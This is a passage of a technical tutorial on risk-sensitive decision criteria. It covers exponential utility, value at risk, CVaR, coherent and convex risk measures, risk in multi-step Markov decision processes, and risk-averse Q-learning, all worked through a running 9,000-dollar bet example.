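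To find a client's risk tolerance, *T*, an analyst can ask about an even chance of winning some amount or losing half of it. The analyst raises the amount until the client is no longer sure about playing. If the client has exponential utility, that amount is 0.96*T*, so most analysts take it as *T*. Someone who would risk 5,000 dollars to win 10,000, but no more, has a risk tolerance of roughly 10,000 dollars and should decline the 9,000-dollar bet.

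A careful analyst then checks the figure against other gambles, which do not always give the same answer. The certainty equivalents of 300 to 400 that Kahneman and Tversky estimated for a 50% chance of 1,000 imply a risk tolerance between about 550 and 1,200. A person with *T* = 1,200 would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing 840, however large the possible gain. Rabin found this difficulty with utility functions in general. Analysts therefore do better to ask about stakes of about the same size as those in the actual decision.

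Exponential utility also limits the value of long shots to a low level. With *T* = 10,000, a 1% chance of 100,000 dollars and a 1% chance of 100 billion dollars are both worth 100.50 dollars, to the nearest cent. *T* also stays the same when the client's wealth changes, so an analyst has to reassess it after a client inherits a fortune or loses a job.

### Value at risk

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, count the difficulty of eliciting utilities among the drawbacks of expected utility. Their tutorial recommends risk measures instead, which summarise a gamble by a single number in the same units as the reward. Value at risk (VaR) is the most familiar. At level α, it is

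VaR_α(*X*) = sup{*t* : P(*X* ≤ *t*) < α},

which means the highest amount *t* up to which the chance of ending with *t* or less stays below α. At a level of 50% it is the median, and as α falls towards zero it approaches the worst case.

Someone who uses an aspiration level fixes an amount and compares the chances of reaching it, while someone who uses value at risk fixes the chance and compares the amounts. *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria* treats both criteria as alternatives to maximising expected value, and gives one algorithm for solving both kinds of problem when the uncertain quantities are normally distributed.

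The 9,000-dollar bet has a VaR of +10 at the 1% level. The probability of losing is only 0.1%, so the outcome at the 1st percentile is still a win. A player who uses this criterion accepts the bet, and the VaR would be the same if the loss were 9 billion dollars.

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh use the example of a 10,000-dollar car to show how much the level matters. In a given year, the owner has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident that costs 2,500 dollars and a 0.5% chance of a major one that destroys the car.

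| | No insurance | High deductible | Low deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (dollars) | −238 | −272 | −330 |
| VaR at 25% (dollars) | 0 | −112 | −322 |
| VaR at 5% (dollars) | −2,500 | −2,112 | −422 |

At the 25% level the owner should buy no insurance, and at the 5% level they should buy the most complete cover. Even if a major accident could cause a million dollars of damage, the VaR of having no insurance would still be −2,500 at the 5% level.

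Combining two gambles can also make VaR worse in a way that is hard to defend. At the 0.15% level, a single 9,000-dollar bet still scores +10, because its chance of loss is only 0.1%. With two independent bets, the chance of at least one loss is 0.1999%, which exceeds 0.15%, so the pair scores −8,990. A bank that applies VaR to each trading desk separately could therefore report a gain at every desk, even though VaR for the whole bank shows a large loss.

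### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the outcomes in the worst fraction α of cases instead of reporting only where that fraction ends. For the 9,000-dollar bet at the 1% level, one tenth of those cases are losses and the rest are wins, so

CVaR = 0.1 × (−9,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −891 dollars,

and the player declines. For Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's uninsured car, CVaR at 5% is −3,250 dollars. If a major accident could cost a million dollars, it falls to −102,250.

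Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not for the bet. The bet's VaR is +10, and since no outcome is higher than that, the average would be the ordinary expected value of 99 cents. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to such cases, which arise whenever a model has a limited number of scenarios. In effect, the extended definition averages the losses with only enough of the wins to make up the worst 1%.

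An earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate both measures at once. In terms of gains, the formula is

CVaR_α(*X*) = max over *t* of { *t* − (1/α) E[max(*t* − *X*, 0)] }.

The expression in braces is a target *t* minus 1/α times the average shortfall below *t*. For the bet at the 1% level, *t* = 0 gives 0 − 100 × 9 = −900, *t* = 10 gives 10 − 100 × 9.01 = −891, and *t* = 20 gives −1,881. The maximum, −891, is the CVaR, and the *t* that produces it, 10, is the VaR. The formula is useful because a computer can search for the best portfolio and the best *t* together. With a finite list of scenarios, this is often a linear programme, which computers can solve even when it is very large.

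CVaR ignores whatever happens outside the chosen fraction. A player who uses it at the 1% level would refuse a 99% chance of a million dollars if the remaining 1% meant losing one dollar. The player would also decline the 9,000-dollar bet at every level below about 90%, because its CVaR is 10 − 9.01/α at any level α of 0.1% or more. For this reason, people often combine CVaR with the average. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention work that maximises expected return subject to a limit on CVaR, and work that balances the two in a single score.

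### The coherence axioms

The trouble with combining gambles under VaR led to a list of conditions that a sensible measure should meet. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called any measure that satisfies them *coherent*. In terms of gains, where ρ(*X*) is the score of gamble *X*, they are:

- *Monotonicity*: if *X* pays at least as much as *Y* in every case, then ρ(*X*) ≥ ρ(*Y*).
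- *Translation*: adding a sure amount *a* to a gamble raises its score by *a*.
- *Positive homogeneity*: multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- *Superadditivity*: ρ(*X* + *Y*) ≥ ρ(*X*) + ρ(*Y*), so combining gambles never makes the total score worse. (For losses, the inequality points the other way, and the usual name is subadditivity.)

The expected value, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four properties. VaR fails superadditivity, as the two bets showed. CVaR at the same 0.15% level gives each bet a score of −5,997 and the pair a score of −8,996, which is better than the sum of the separate scores, −11,993. The variance penalty fails monotonicity, since a player who uses it can turn down a free ticket.

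Every coherent measure on a finite set of outcomes amounts to the lowest expected value over some set of probabilities. For CVaR at the 1% level, the set contains all probabilities that make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as stated. The least favourable of these raise the chance of losing the 9,000-dollar bet from 0.001 to 0.1, which gives an expected value of −891 again. A player who uses CVaR therefore acts like someone who maximises expected value but assumes the least favourable probabilities in the set.

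Positive homogeneity is the hardest condition to accept because it implies that the size of a bet never affects whether to take it. If a player declines the 9,000-dollar bet because its CVaR is negative, they must also decline a bet that wins 1 cent or loses 9 dollars at the same odds. Most people who turn down the large bet would not worry about the small one. The decision analysts' example of two lottery tickets that differed only in scale shows why that is reasonable.

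Follmer and Schied, in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, discuss a wider class, the convex measures, which need not satisfy positive homogeneity. An equal mixture of two gambles must still score at least as well as the average of their separate scores, which favours diversification. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility belongs to this class. With *T* = 100,000, a player values the 9,000-dollar bet at +0.57 dollars and accepts, but values a bet ten times as large at −46 dollars and declines.

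Superadditivity also has exceptions in practice. If two subsidiaries each hold one of the bets and neither is liable for the other's debts, a loss at one does not harm the other's creditors, but after a merger the same loss may bankrupt the combined company.

### A cap on the probability of disaster

A decision-maker can also treat risk separately from the score, by excluding options that are too dangerous and choosing the one with the highest expected value among the rest. Suppose a disaster means losing 9,000 dollars or more. If its probability is capped at 1 in 500, the 9,000-dollar bet is allowed, and the player takes it because it has the higher expected value. If the cap is 1 in 2,000, the player has to decline.

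This is easy to explain to a board or a regulator, but the cap creates a sharp cutoff. It rules out any option whose disaster probability is even slightly above the cap, however much good the option would do, yet an option just below the cap beats a perfectly safe one if it is better by a cent in expected value. Like VaR, the cap ignores how far a loss exceeds 9,000 dollars, except through the effect on the average.

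A cap on the probability of disaster in each decision doesn't limit the total risk over many decisions. If the cap is 1 in 1,000, a player who takes a thousand independent bets at that limit has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Keeping the total below 1% would require a cap of about 1 in 100,000 on each bet. Whoever sets the cap therefore has to say what period and which decisions it covers.

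| Criterion | Setting | Score of the bet (dollars unless stated) | Verdict | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None | +0.99 | Accept | Ignores the size of the stake if the average is the same |
| Most likely outcome | None | +10 | Accept | Ignores every other outcome |
| Aspiration level | Lose nothing | 99.9%, against 100% for declining | Decline | Treats all failures alike |
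| Aspiration level | Gain at least 5 | 99.9%, against 0% for declining | Accept | Treats all failures alike |
| Expected value minus *K* × variance | *K* = 0.000013 | −0.06 | Decline | Can reject a free lottery ticket |
| Worst case | None | −9,000 | Decline | Rejects any venture with a possible loss |
| Hurwicz | Equal weights | −4,495 | Decline | Ignores probabilities |
| Exponential utility | *T* = 10,000 | −4.6 | Decline | Puts a low ceiling on long shots |
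| Exponential utility | *T* = 100,000 | +0.57 | Accept | Puts a ceiling on long shots, though a higher one |
| VaR | 1% | +10 | Accept | Ignores how bad the rare losses are |
| CVaR | 1% | −891 | Decline | Ignores gains outside the worst cases |
| Expected value with a cap on disaster | 1 in 500 | +0.99 | Accept | Cuts off sharply at the cap |
| Expected value with a cap on disaster | 1 in 2,000 | Not allowed | Decline | Cuts off sharply at the cap |

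### Who sets the number

Most of these criteria contain a number that does not come from the odds or payoffs. One sensible person may accept the 9,000-dollar bet and another refuse it, so a criterion that can represent both people must include something that differs between them, such as *T*, *K* or α.

A person who uses expected value or the worst case has still chosen a level of risk aversion, perhaps without noticing. Expected value is CVaR at a level of 100%, or exponential utility with an unlimited risk tolerance, and the worst case is the opposite extreme of both scales. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold first among the drawbacks of constraints, since a badly chosen threshold makes the rule too permissive or too restrictive. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe the usual choices of risk measure and trade-off as ad hoc.

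When a risk falls only on the person who decides, that person can decide what payment would justify it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard imagines someone being offered 1,000 dollars to swallow a pill that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing them painlessly. In an essay reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), he argues that only that person, or an agent they have appointed, may ethically decide whether the payment is enough.

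Howard uses a different rule for people who impose a risk of death on others without their consent. Under this rule, society should set a limit based on its own experience, and a court should be able to forbid anyone from exceeding it unless they have insurance to compensate the victims. An engineer who designs a dam can estimate the chance that it will fail, but on this view the engineer has no special authority to decide what chance the town below must accept. It makes sense to divide the work the same way for a cap on financial disaster. Analysts can estimate the probabilities and show what each cap would cost, while the people who would bear the loss, or their representatives, choose among the caps. The choice is harder when those people disagree or when some of them are not yet born.

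Stochastic dominance does not need the number. It ranks one option above another only when every decision-maker in a given class would agree. In its second-order form, *X* dominates *Y* if, for every possible target, the average shortfall of *X* from the target is no larger than that of *Y*. Everyone who maximises the expected value of an increasing, risk-averse utility function then finds *X* at least as good as *Y*. By this standard the free lottery ticket dominates having no ticket, which shows that the variance penalty is wrong to rank the ticket lower.

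But it does not rank the 9,000-dollar bet against declining. For a target of zero, the average shortfall is 9 dollars with the bet and zero without it. For a target of 10 dollars, the average shortfall is 9.01 dollars with the bet and 10 dollars without it. Nor does it rank any other bet with a positive expected value and a possible loss against declining. To handle such cases, Cen and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for an option that no other option dominates. In their experiments, the algorithm performed about as well as methods that maximise the average and gave better trade-offs against risk. If the only options are the 9,000-dollar bet and declining, neither dominates the other, so the algorithm could choose either.

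## Risk in decisions with many steps

Everything so far has scored one gamble at a time. An agent that acts in many steps faces a chain of gambles, and the number of possible plans explodes as the chain gets longer. If the aim is expected reward, dynamic programming finds the best plan quickly by starting at the last step and working backwards. Let *V*ₜ(*s*) be the highest expected reward the agent can still collect from state *s* at step *t*, with *V* = 0 after the last step. Then

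*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.

This works because expected values add. Whatever the agent has already collected adds the same amount to the expected total of every action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing the next one. Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s, stated the principle that once the first decision is made, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the state the agent has reached.

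Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, uses the example of an agent that crosses an 8 by 4 grid along a windy cliff in at most 30 steps, choosing among four directions at each step. Dynamic programming takes about 30 × 32² × 4, or 123,000, small calculations. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 moves, without counting the possible effects of the wind.

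### Utilities in place of rewards

Koenig and Simmons showed that an agent that cares about risk will usually get wrong answers if it replaces each reward with its utility and leaves the method unchanged, because the utilities of the individual rewards don't add up to the utility of their total. Suppose the utility of having spent *c* is −√*c*. Spending 4 at once has a utility of −2. Four payments of 1 have a utility of −1 each, which adds up to −4, although the agent has spent the same amount.

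This utility function is risk-seeking, which could suit a robot in a race where second place is worth no more than last. In Koenig and Simmons's example, the agent first spends either 0.10 or 1.00, depending on chance. It then chooses between spending 0.48 for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of spending 0.10 or 1.00.

| Already spent | Expected utility of the sure payment | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
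|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | Gamble |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | Sure payment |

Replacing each cost with its own utility gives −0.693 for the sure payment and −0.658 for the gamble, however much the agent has already spent. The agent would therefore always gamble, which is a mistake after it has spent 1.00. The right choice depends on what the agent has already spent, and dynamic programming discards that information.

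A variance penalty can also make an agent turn down a free gain. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1. If it always takes the 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the 1 only after receiving 0, its total is always 1. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy scores higher, so an agent that has already received 1 refuses another to keep its total at 1. They warn that such an agent may even seek out losses after unexpectedly large gains.

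### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a well-known claim in reinforcement learning that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that were true without conditions, a designer who wanted a cautious agent would only have to find the right reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions. They represent a goal as a ranking of gambles over *histories*, the full records of what the agent has observed and done. Their first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If these hold, some utility function ranks the histories, and the designer can reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, so that the rewards add up to the final utility. But the reward for one action may depend on everything that came before it. In the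 example above, the sure payment of 0.48 earns −0.445 after the agent has spent 0.10 and only −0.217 after it has spent 1.00.

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest experience. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(*t*) that depends on *t* alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward *r*(*t*) and a discount factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that

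*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*)

for every history *h*.

The square-root utility breaks the fifth axiom. Let *t* be a payment of 1. Later costs of 0 and 1 differ in utility by 1 on their own and by 0.41 after the payment. Later costs of 1 and 4 also differ by 1 on their own, but by 0.82 after the payment, so no single factor scales both differences.

Other goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a player caps the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,500 and otherwise maximises expected value. The player must decline the 9,000-dollar bet, which carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. But if a coin toss decides whether the bet takes place, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and the player accepts. Independence rules out this reversal, and Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in Markov decision processes with constraints. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024)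 objects that the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that a person cannot compare or measure on a common scale. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments no Markov reward can express certain tasks, such as taking opposite actions in two states, no matter which action goes with which state. It also gives an efficient algorithm for determining whether a suitable reward exists.

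Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble with variance penalties to the fifth axiom, and repair their example by letting the reward depend on a fuller record of the past. That can reproduce the best policy in a particular problem, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. Suppose a player scores each gamble by its mean minus its variance. The player prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. If each sure amount is replaced by an even chance of getting that amount or losing 10, the gamble with the 1 scores −34.75 and the gamble with the 0 scores −30, so the player prefers the gamble with the 0. No reward signal can represent that ranking of gambles, however much of the past it depends on.

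### Exponential utility

There is one family of risk-sensitive utility functions for which the agent can still forget the past. Howard and Matheson applied it to Markov decision processes in 1972, and Koenig and Simmons built on their work. If *w* is what the agent has collected so far, *x* is what it will still collect and *T* is its risk tolerance, then

−e^(−(*w*+*x*)/*T*) = e^(−*w*/*T*) × (−e^(−*x*/*T*)).

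Past gains and losses multiply the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change the options' order. In terms of certainty equivalents, adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Koenig and Simmons explain that only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. Ross singled out the same two kinds for repeated bets.

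The agent can therefore work backwards as before, with a certainty equivalent in place of the average:

*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over *a* of −*T* ln Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) e^(−[*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*′)]/*T*).

The formula treats each later state as a sure amount equal to that state's certainty equivalent. According to Marthe, this takes computation of the same order as for expected reward. If an agent with *T* = 100,000 is offered the 9,000-dollar bet on three successive days, it values each bet at 0.57 dollars and the whole series, without discounting, at 1.72 dollars. It accepts the third bet whether or not it lost the first two.

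Exponential utility also shows what was missing from the plan of putting utilities in place of rewards. Shift the utility function so that gaining nothing has a utility of zero, which makes it 1 − e^(−*x*/*T*). For a payment *r* followed by a total of *x*,

1 − e^(−(*r*+*x*)/*T*) = (1 − e^(−*r*/*T*)) + e^(−*r*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*x*/*T*)).

This has the form given in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with the utility of the payment as the new reward and e^(−*r*/*T*) as the new discount factor. So a designer can replace rewards with utilities after all, provided the discount factor changes too. The factor is above 1 after a loss, which the fifth axiom does not allow. But Bowling and colleagues show that without this upper limit, the axiom is equivalent to requiring that a shared past never changes a preference.

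The drawback is that the agent is no more careful when it is down to its last 9,000 dollars than when it was rich. Decision analysts face the same problem with their clients.

### Why discounting brings in the date

Discounting makes this less simple. With a discount factor γ, a gamble *X* at step *t* adds γᵗ*X* to the return. The certainty equivalent of γᵗ*X* at risk tolerance *T* is γᵗ times the certainty equivalent of *X* at risk tolerance *T*/γᵗ. An agent with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles, and discounting makes later gambles smaller, so the agent is closer to risk-neutral about later gambles than about earlier ones.

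Suppose an agent with *T* = 10,000 and γ = 0.9 can take the 9,000-dollar bet every day. Its effective risk tolerance rises to about 43,700 dollars by the 15th day, just short of what the bet requires, and to 48,600 on the 16th, which is enough. The best policy is therefore to decline for 15 days and accept from then on, although the bet never changes. If the agent treats the 16th day as a new day one, it will decline again.

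Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2024) point out in *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* that discounting and random ending are not interchangeable for a risk-averse agent. Designers often use a discount factor of 0.9 to represent a 10% chance that the process ends at each step, and the two give the same expected reward. If every step has a reward of −0.2, for example, the expected total is −2 either way. With discounting, the total is certain to be −2, so risk aversion makes no difference. With random ending, the process may run for a very long time, so the certainty equivalent falls as the agent becomes more cautious. It has no lower limit once *T* is below about 1.9, because the weight on each extra step then grows faster than the chance of reaching it shrinks.

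### A plan the agent abandons half-way

CVaR, the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, is not time-consistent, so the plan it ranks best at the start may no longer rank best after the agent has carried out part of it.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing 20,000 dollars in the morning. If it loses the money, someone offers it the 9,000-dollar bet in the afternoon. The agent judges plans by CVaR at the 1% level.

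| Plan after a loss in the morning | CVaR judged at the start (dollars) | CVaR of the afternoon alone (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | −19,999.01 | −891 |
| Decline | −20,000 | 0 |

At the start, the worst 1% of cases are exactly those in which the agent loses the 20,000. CVaR averages over all of them, so the agent is risk-neutral within that group, and the bet improves the average by 99 cents. Once the morning's loss has happened, the agent considers the worst 1% of what may follow, and by that measure the bet is terrible. Counting the 20,000 again in the afternoon would not change the agent's choice, because it lowers the scores for taking and refusing the bet equally.

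If the morning goes well and someone offers the bet anyway, accepting and declining score the same under the plan made at the start, because a loss of 9,000 dollars is not among the worst 1% of cases. But by the afternoon the agent strictly prefers to decline.

Marthe gives an example with value at risk, using the lower quartile (the 25% level). An agent must choose between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Taken alone, the gamble has a lower quartile of 0, so the agent takes the 0.5. Now suppose the agent has only a one-in-three chance of facing this choice and otherwise receives 1. If it plans to gamble, its chance of ending with nothing is one in six, so the lower quartile is 1. If it plans to take the 0.5, the lower quartile is 0.5. It should therefore plan to gamble, but if it does face the choice, it will prefer the sure 0.5.

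Buchak's theory had the same problem with the Allais gambles, and the same two replies apply. The agent can commit to its plan, or it can plan for the fact that it will change its mind. It is easier to commit a program to a plan than a person, but it is less clear that the program's owner would want it to keep to a plan that risks another 9,000 dollars after it has lost 20,000.

### Carrying the total along

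One remedy is to add the reward collected so far to the state. The square-root agent then has separate states for "spent 0.10" and "spent 1.00", and can act differently in each. This works for any utility function. The designer sets every reward to zero except the final one, which equals the utility of the total, and ordinary dynamic programming then finds the policy with the highest expected utility.

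Including the total reward so far in each state makes the problem larger. Mannor and Tsitsiklis calculate that if rewards are whole numbers between −*K* and *K*, a problem with *S* states and *H* steps needs at most *S* × (2*KH* + 1) enlarged states. With 100 states, 50 steps and rewards of up to 10 whole dollars, that is about 100,000, or about 10 million if rewards are counted in cents. The number can grow exponentially with the number of steps if rewards are not whole numbers.

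Optimising CVaR takes a further step because CVaR is not an expected utility. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula from the previous section lets one fix a target, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, and then search for the best target. In the example above, −19,990 dollars is a best target. After the morning's loss, declining leaves the agent 10 dollars short for certain, while the bet leaves it 9.01 dollars short on average, so it takes the bet. The agent has to keep track of the target and its running total throughout. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this adds a continuous variable to the state, which makes policies much harder to compute and use.

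An enlarged state lets the agent follow the morning's plan. It gives the agent no reason to like that plan in the afternoon.

### Applying risk afresh at each step

The other remedy is to change the criterion to nested CVaR. The agent works backwards from the last step, and at every step it applies CVaR to the next reward plus the value of the next state. In the example, it values the afternoon at zero, plans from the start to decline the bet, and then declines it. Nested CVaR is time-consistent by construction, requires no memory of past rewards, and takes little more computation than expected reward.

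Nested CVaR can differ greatly from the CVaR of the total. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing 100 dollars each day, independently, and computes CVaR at the 10% level. Its CVaR for any one day is −100. Over two days, nested CVaR is −200, an outcome with a probability of 1%, while the CVaR of the total is −110. Over ten days, nested CVaR is −1,000, while the CVaR of the total is about −285. An agent using nested CVaR therefore behaves as if it will lose money on all ten days, although the probability of that is one in ten billion.

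The valuation also depends on when the agent learns of its losses. If it learns of both days' losses together at the end of the second day, nested CVaR gives −110 instead of −200 for the same losses. Su and colleagues object that such measures are hard to interpret for this reason, and prove that nested CVaR can fall without limit when the agent sums undiscounted negative rewards, even if the process is certain to end. A designer who picks the 10% level because a regulator asked for it has no simple way to say what level the nested agent actually uses.

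### What dynamic programming can optimise

Some of these difficulties are unavoidable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps has a policy whose total reward has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most *v*, where λ and *v* are given numbers. This is true even if the policy may use the whole history and make random choices. So nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

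The proof turns a well-known puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. In the planning problem, the process ends at once with probability ½ and a total of zero. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance of the total is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, which the agent can achieve with 3, 5 and 8 but not with 3, 5 and 9. A method that could always plan for zero variance quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

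Restricting the policy to the date and the current state does not make planning easier, because the problem is then *strongly* NP-hard, which means hard even when all the numbers are small. When the state includes the reward so far and rewards are whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis find workable methods. One checks whether a policy can have a mean of exactly λ and a variance of at most *v*, in time polynomial in the size of the largest reward. They also give approximations for the general case. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem as lacking an efficient method before offering its own.

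A second group of results concerns which criteria the backward method can handle. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) showed that ordinary dynamic programming can already optimise exactly any criterion that an agent can optimise by computing the whole distribution of returns in each state instead of one number. Some researchers had hoped that tracking distributions would overcome the backward method's limits. Its benefits must be of another kind, such as more stable behaviour.

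According to Marthe's thesis, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous criteria that the backward method optimises exactly, with or without distributions, are the exponential utilities and their limit, the plain average. Such criteria must meet two conditions. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which value at risk fails. The second is that adding the same sure amount to two gambles must not change which is better. Only linear and exponential utilities meet this second condition, which rules out the square-root utility, for example.

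Despite the theorem, an agent can still optimise CVaR by enlarging the state. The theorem also doesn't imply that people should have exponential utility, which is convenient to compute with but may not match what anybody wants. But exponential policies can serve as candidates for other criteria. Marthe shows that as the risk tolerance varies, the best policy changes only at certain breakpoints. His algorithm finds these policies, scores each by the criterion the user cares about, such as CVaR, and picks the best. It did better than existing methods on the windy cliff and on an inventory problem, though it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

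Su and colleagues get a stronger result by dropping the discount factor. They consider processes with positive and negative rewards that are certain to end eventually under every fixed rule. For exponential utility, if the best value is finite, some *stationary* policy (one that uses the same rule at every step, regardless of the past) is optimal. The same holds for the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which at level α is the highest value, over all risk tolerances *T*, of the certainty equivalent plus *T* ln α. According to their comparison, optimal policies for value at risk and CVaR must depend on history, with or without discounting.

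A stationary policy is easy to interpret. In one test, a gambler wins each round with probability 0.68 and can stake any part of a small capital or quit. The game also ends if the capital reaches 7 or runs out. With EVaR at a level of 0.2, the gambler quits at once. At 0.4, the gambler stakes 1 at a time but quits when only 1 is left, so never goes broke. At 0.7, the gambler stakes even the last unit, and at 0.9 the stakes are larger.

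For the 9,000-dollar bet, EVaR at the 1% level is about −6,730 dollars, compared with −891 for CVaR and +10 for value at risk. CVaR in effect raises the chance of loss to 0.1, and EVaR raises it to about 0.75. Su and colleagues recommend EVaR partly because it stays close to CVaR and value at risk at the same level, but this bet is an exception. A designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR to make planning easier, and keeps the level at 1%, gets a far more cautious agent when losses are rare and large.

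## Learning agents that do not maximise the average

The planning methods described so far mostly start from a Markov decision process with known probabilities. A learning agent usually has no such model and must improve its estimates from one outcome at a time. This is easy with averages, because the agent only moves its old estimate slightly towards the newest result, but other criteria need a different update.

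### Keeping the worst result

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate for action *a* in state *s* by

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where η is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. Heger's worst-case version, Q̂-learning, uses

*Q̂*(*s*, *a*) ← min(*Q̂*(*s*, *a*), *r* + γ max *Q̂*(*s*′, *a*′)).

The agent still assumes that it will take its best action in the next state, but it keeps whichever is lower, the old estimate or the new result. The estimates can therefore only fall, so the designer has to start them high, because an estimate that starts too low stays too low. Heger worked with costs instead of rewards, so his rule keeps the larger number, and *SQT* (2024) gives it in that form.

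Suppose an agent faces the 9,000-dollar bet repeatedly. Under Q̂-learning, the first win lowers its estimate to 10 dollars. The estimate stays there until the first loss lowers it to −9,000, and the agent declines the bet from then on. For a Q-learning agent with η = 0.001 and an estimate of 10, the same loss lowers the estimate to 0.99, and each further win raises it by a little less than a cent.

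Q̂-learning needs no step size and no estimate of the probabilities, and it has to experience each bad outcome only once. But before the first loss, it has no more warning of the danger than an ordinary learner. García and Fernández call *Q̂* essentially a lower bound on value, which is true only after the agent has experienced the worst outcomes. A single false report of a 9,000-dollar loss from a faulty sensor also makes the agent avoid the action permanently.

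Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 in a cliff world with random outcomes, where the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. According to García and Fernández, it showed extreme pessimism, which can do more harm than good. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe a grid world that suggests why. Any move there may go in the wrong direction, so every policy has the same worst outcome, a series of slips that ends in disaster. An agent that looks only at the worst case therefore has no reason to move towards the goal.

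Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores bad returns whose total probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 1%, it ignores the loss in the 9,000-dollar bet, so it has the same weakness as value at risk.

### Gaskett's compromise

Gaskett's own algorithm, β-pessimistic Q-learning, keeps the gradual updates of ordinary Q-learning but moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ[(1 − β) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) + β min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

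With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. With a higher β, the agent values the next state as if it would take its worst action there with probability β and its best action otherwise. Suppose an agent is on a square next to a cliff, where its best action is worth 10 and stepping off is worth −100. With β = 0.5, the square is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so the agent prefers a path further from the edge.

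García and Fernández report that with β = 0.5 the agent was as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent but, unlike it, reached the goal in some cases.

Heger's algorithm values an action by its worst possible outcome, assuming the agent acts well afterwards, whereas Gaskett's averages over outcomes but allows for the agent acting badly later. If Gaskett's agent faces the 9,000-dollar bet once, there is no later action to allow for, so it values the bet at 99 cents and accepts, whatever β is. Gaskett's algorithm is therefore more useful for keeping a robot away from places where one wrong move is fatal than for avoiding rare losses that no later action could prevent.

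An agent can also be pessimistic about what it knows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines an agent that takes a set of world models with a combined probability of, say, 95%, and maximises expected reward under the least favourable of them. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.50 to a loss rate of 0.0005, 0.46 to 0.001 and 0.04 to 0.003, and adds the most plausible models first. At 95%, it considers only the first two rates. The 9,000-dollar bet then gains at least 99 cents on average, so the agent accepts it. At 97%, it must include the third rate, under which the bet loses about 17 dollars on average, so it declines. Further experience can rule out the third rate and change the decision, whereas a Q̂-learning agent never reconsiders. The pessimistic agent can also defer to a mentor.

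### Giving bad surprises more weight

The expression in square brackets in the Q-learning rule, called the *temporal difference*, is how much better or worse a result was than the agent had estimated. Mihatsch and Neuneier's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) accounts for risk by transforming this difference instead of the whole return. The algorithm multiplies positive differences by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse, and a negative κ makes it risk-seeking.

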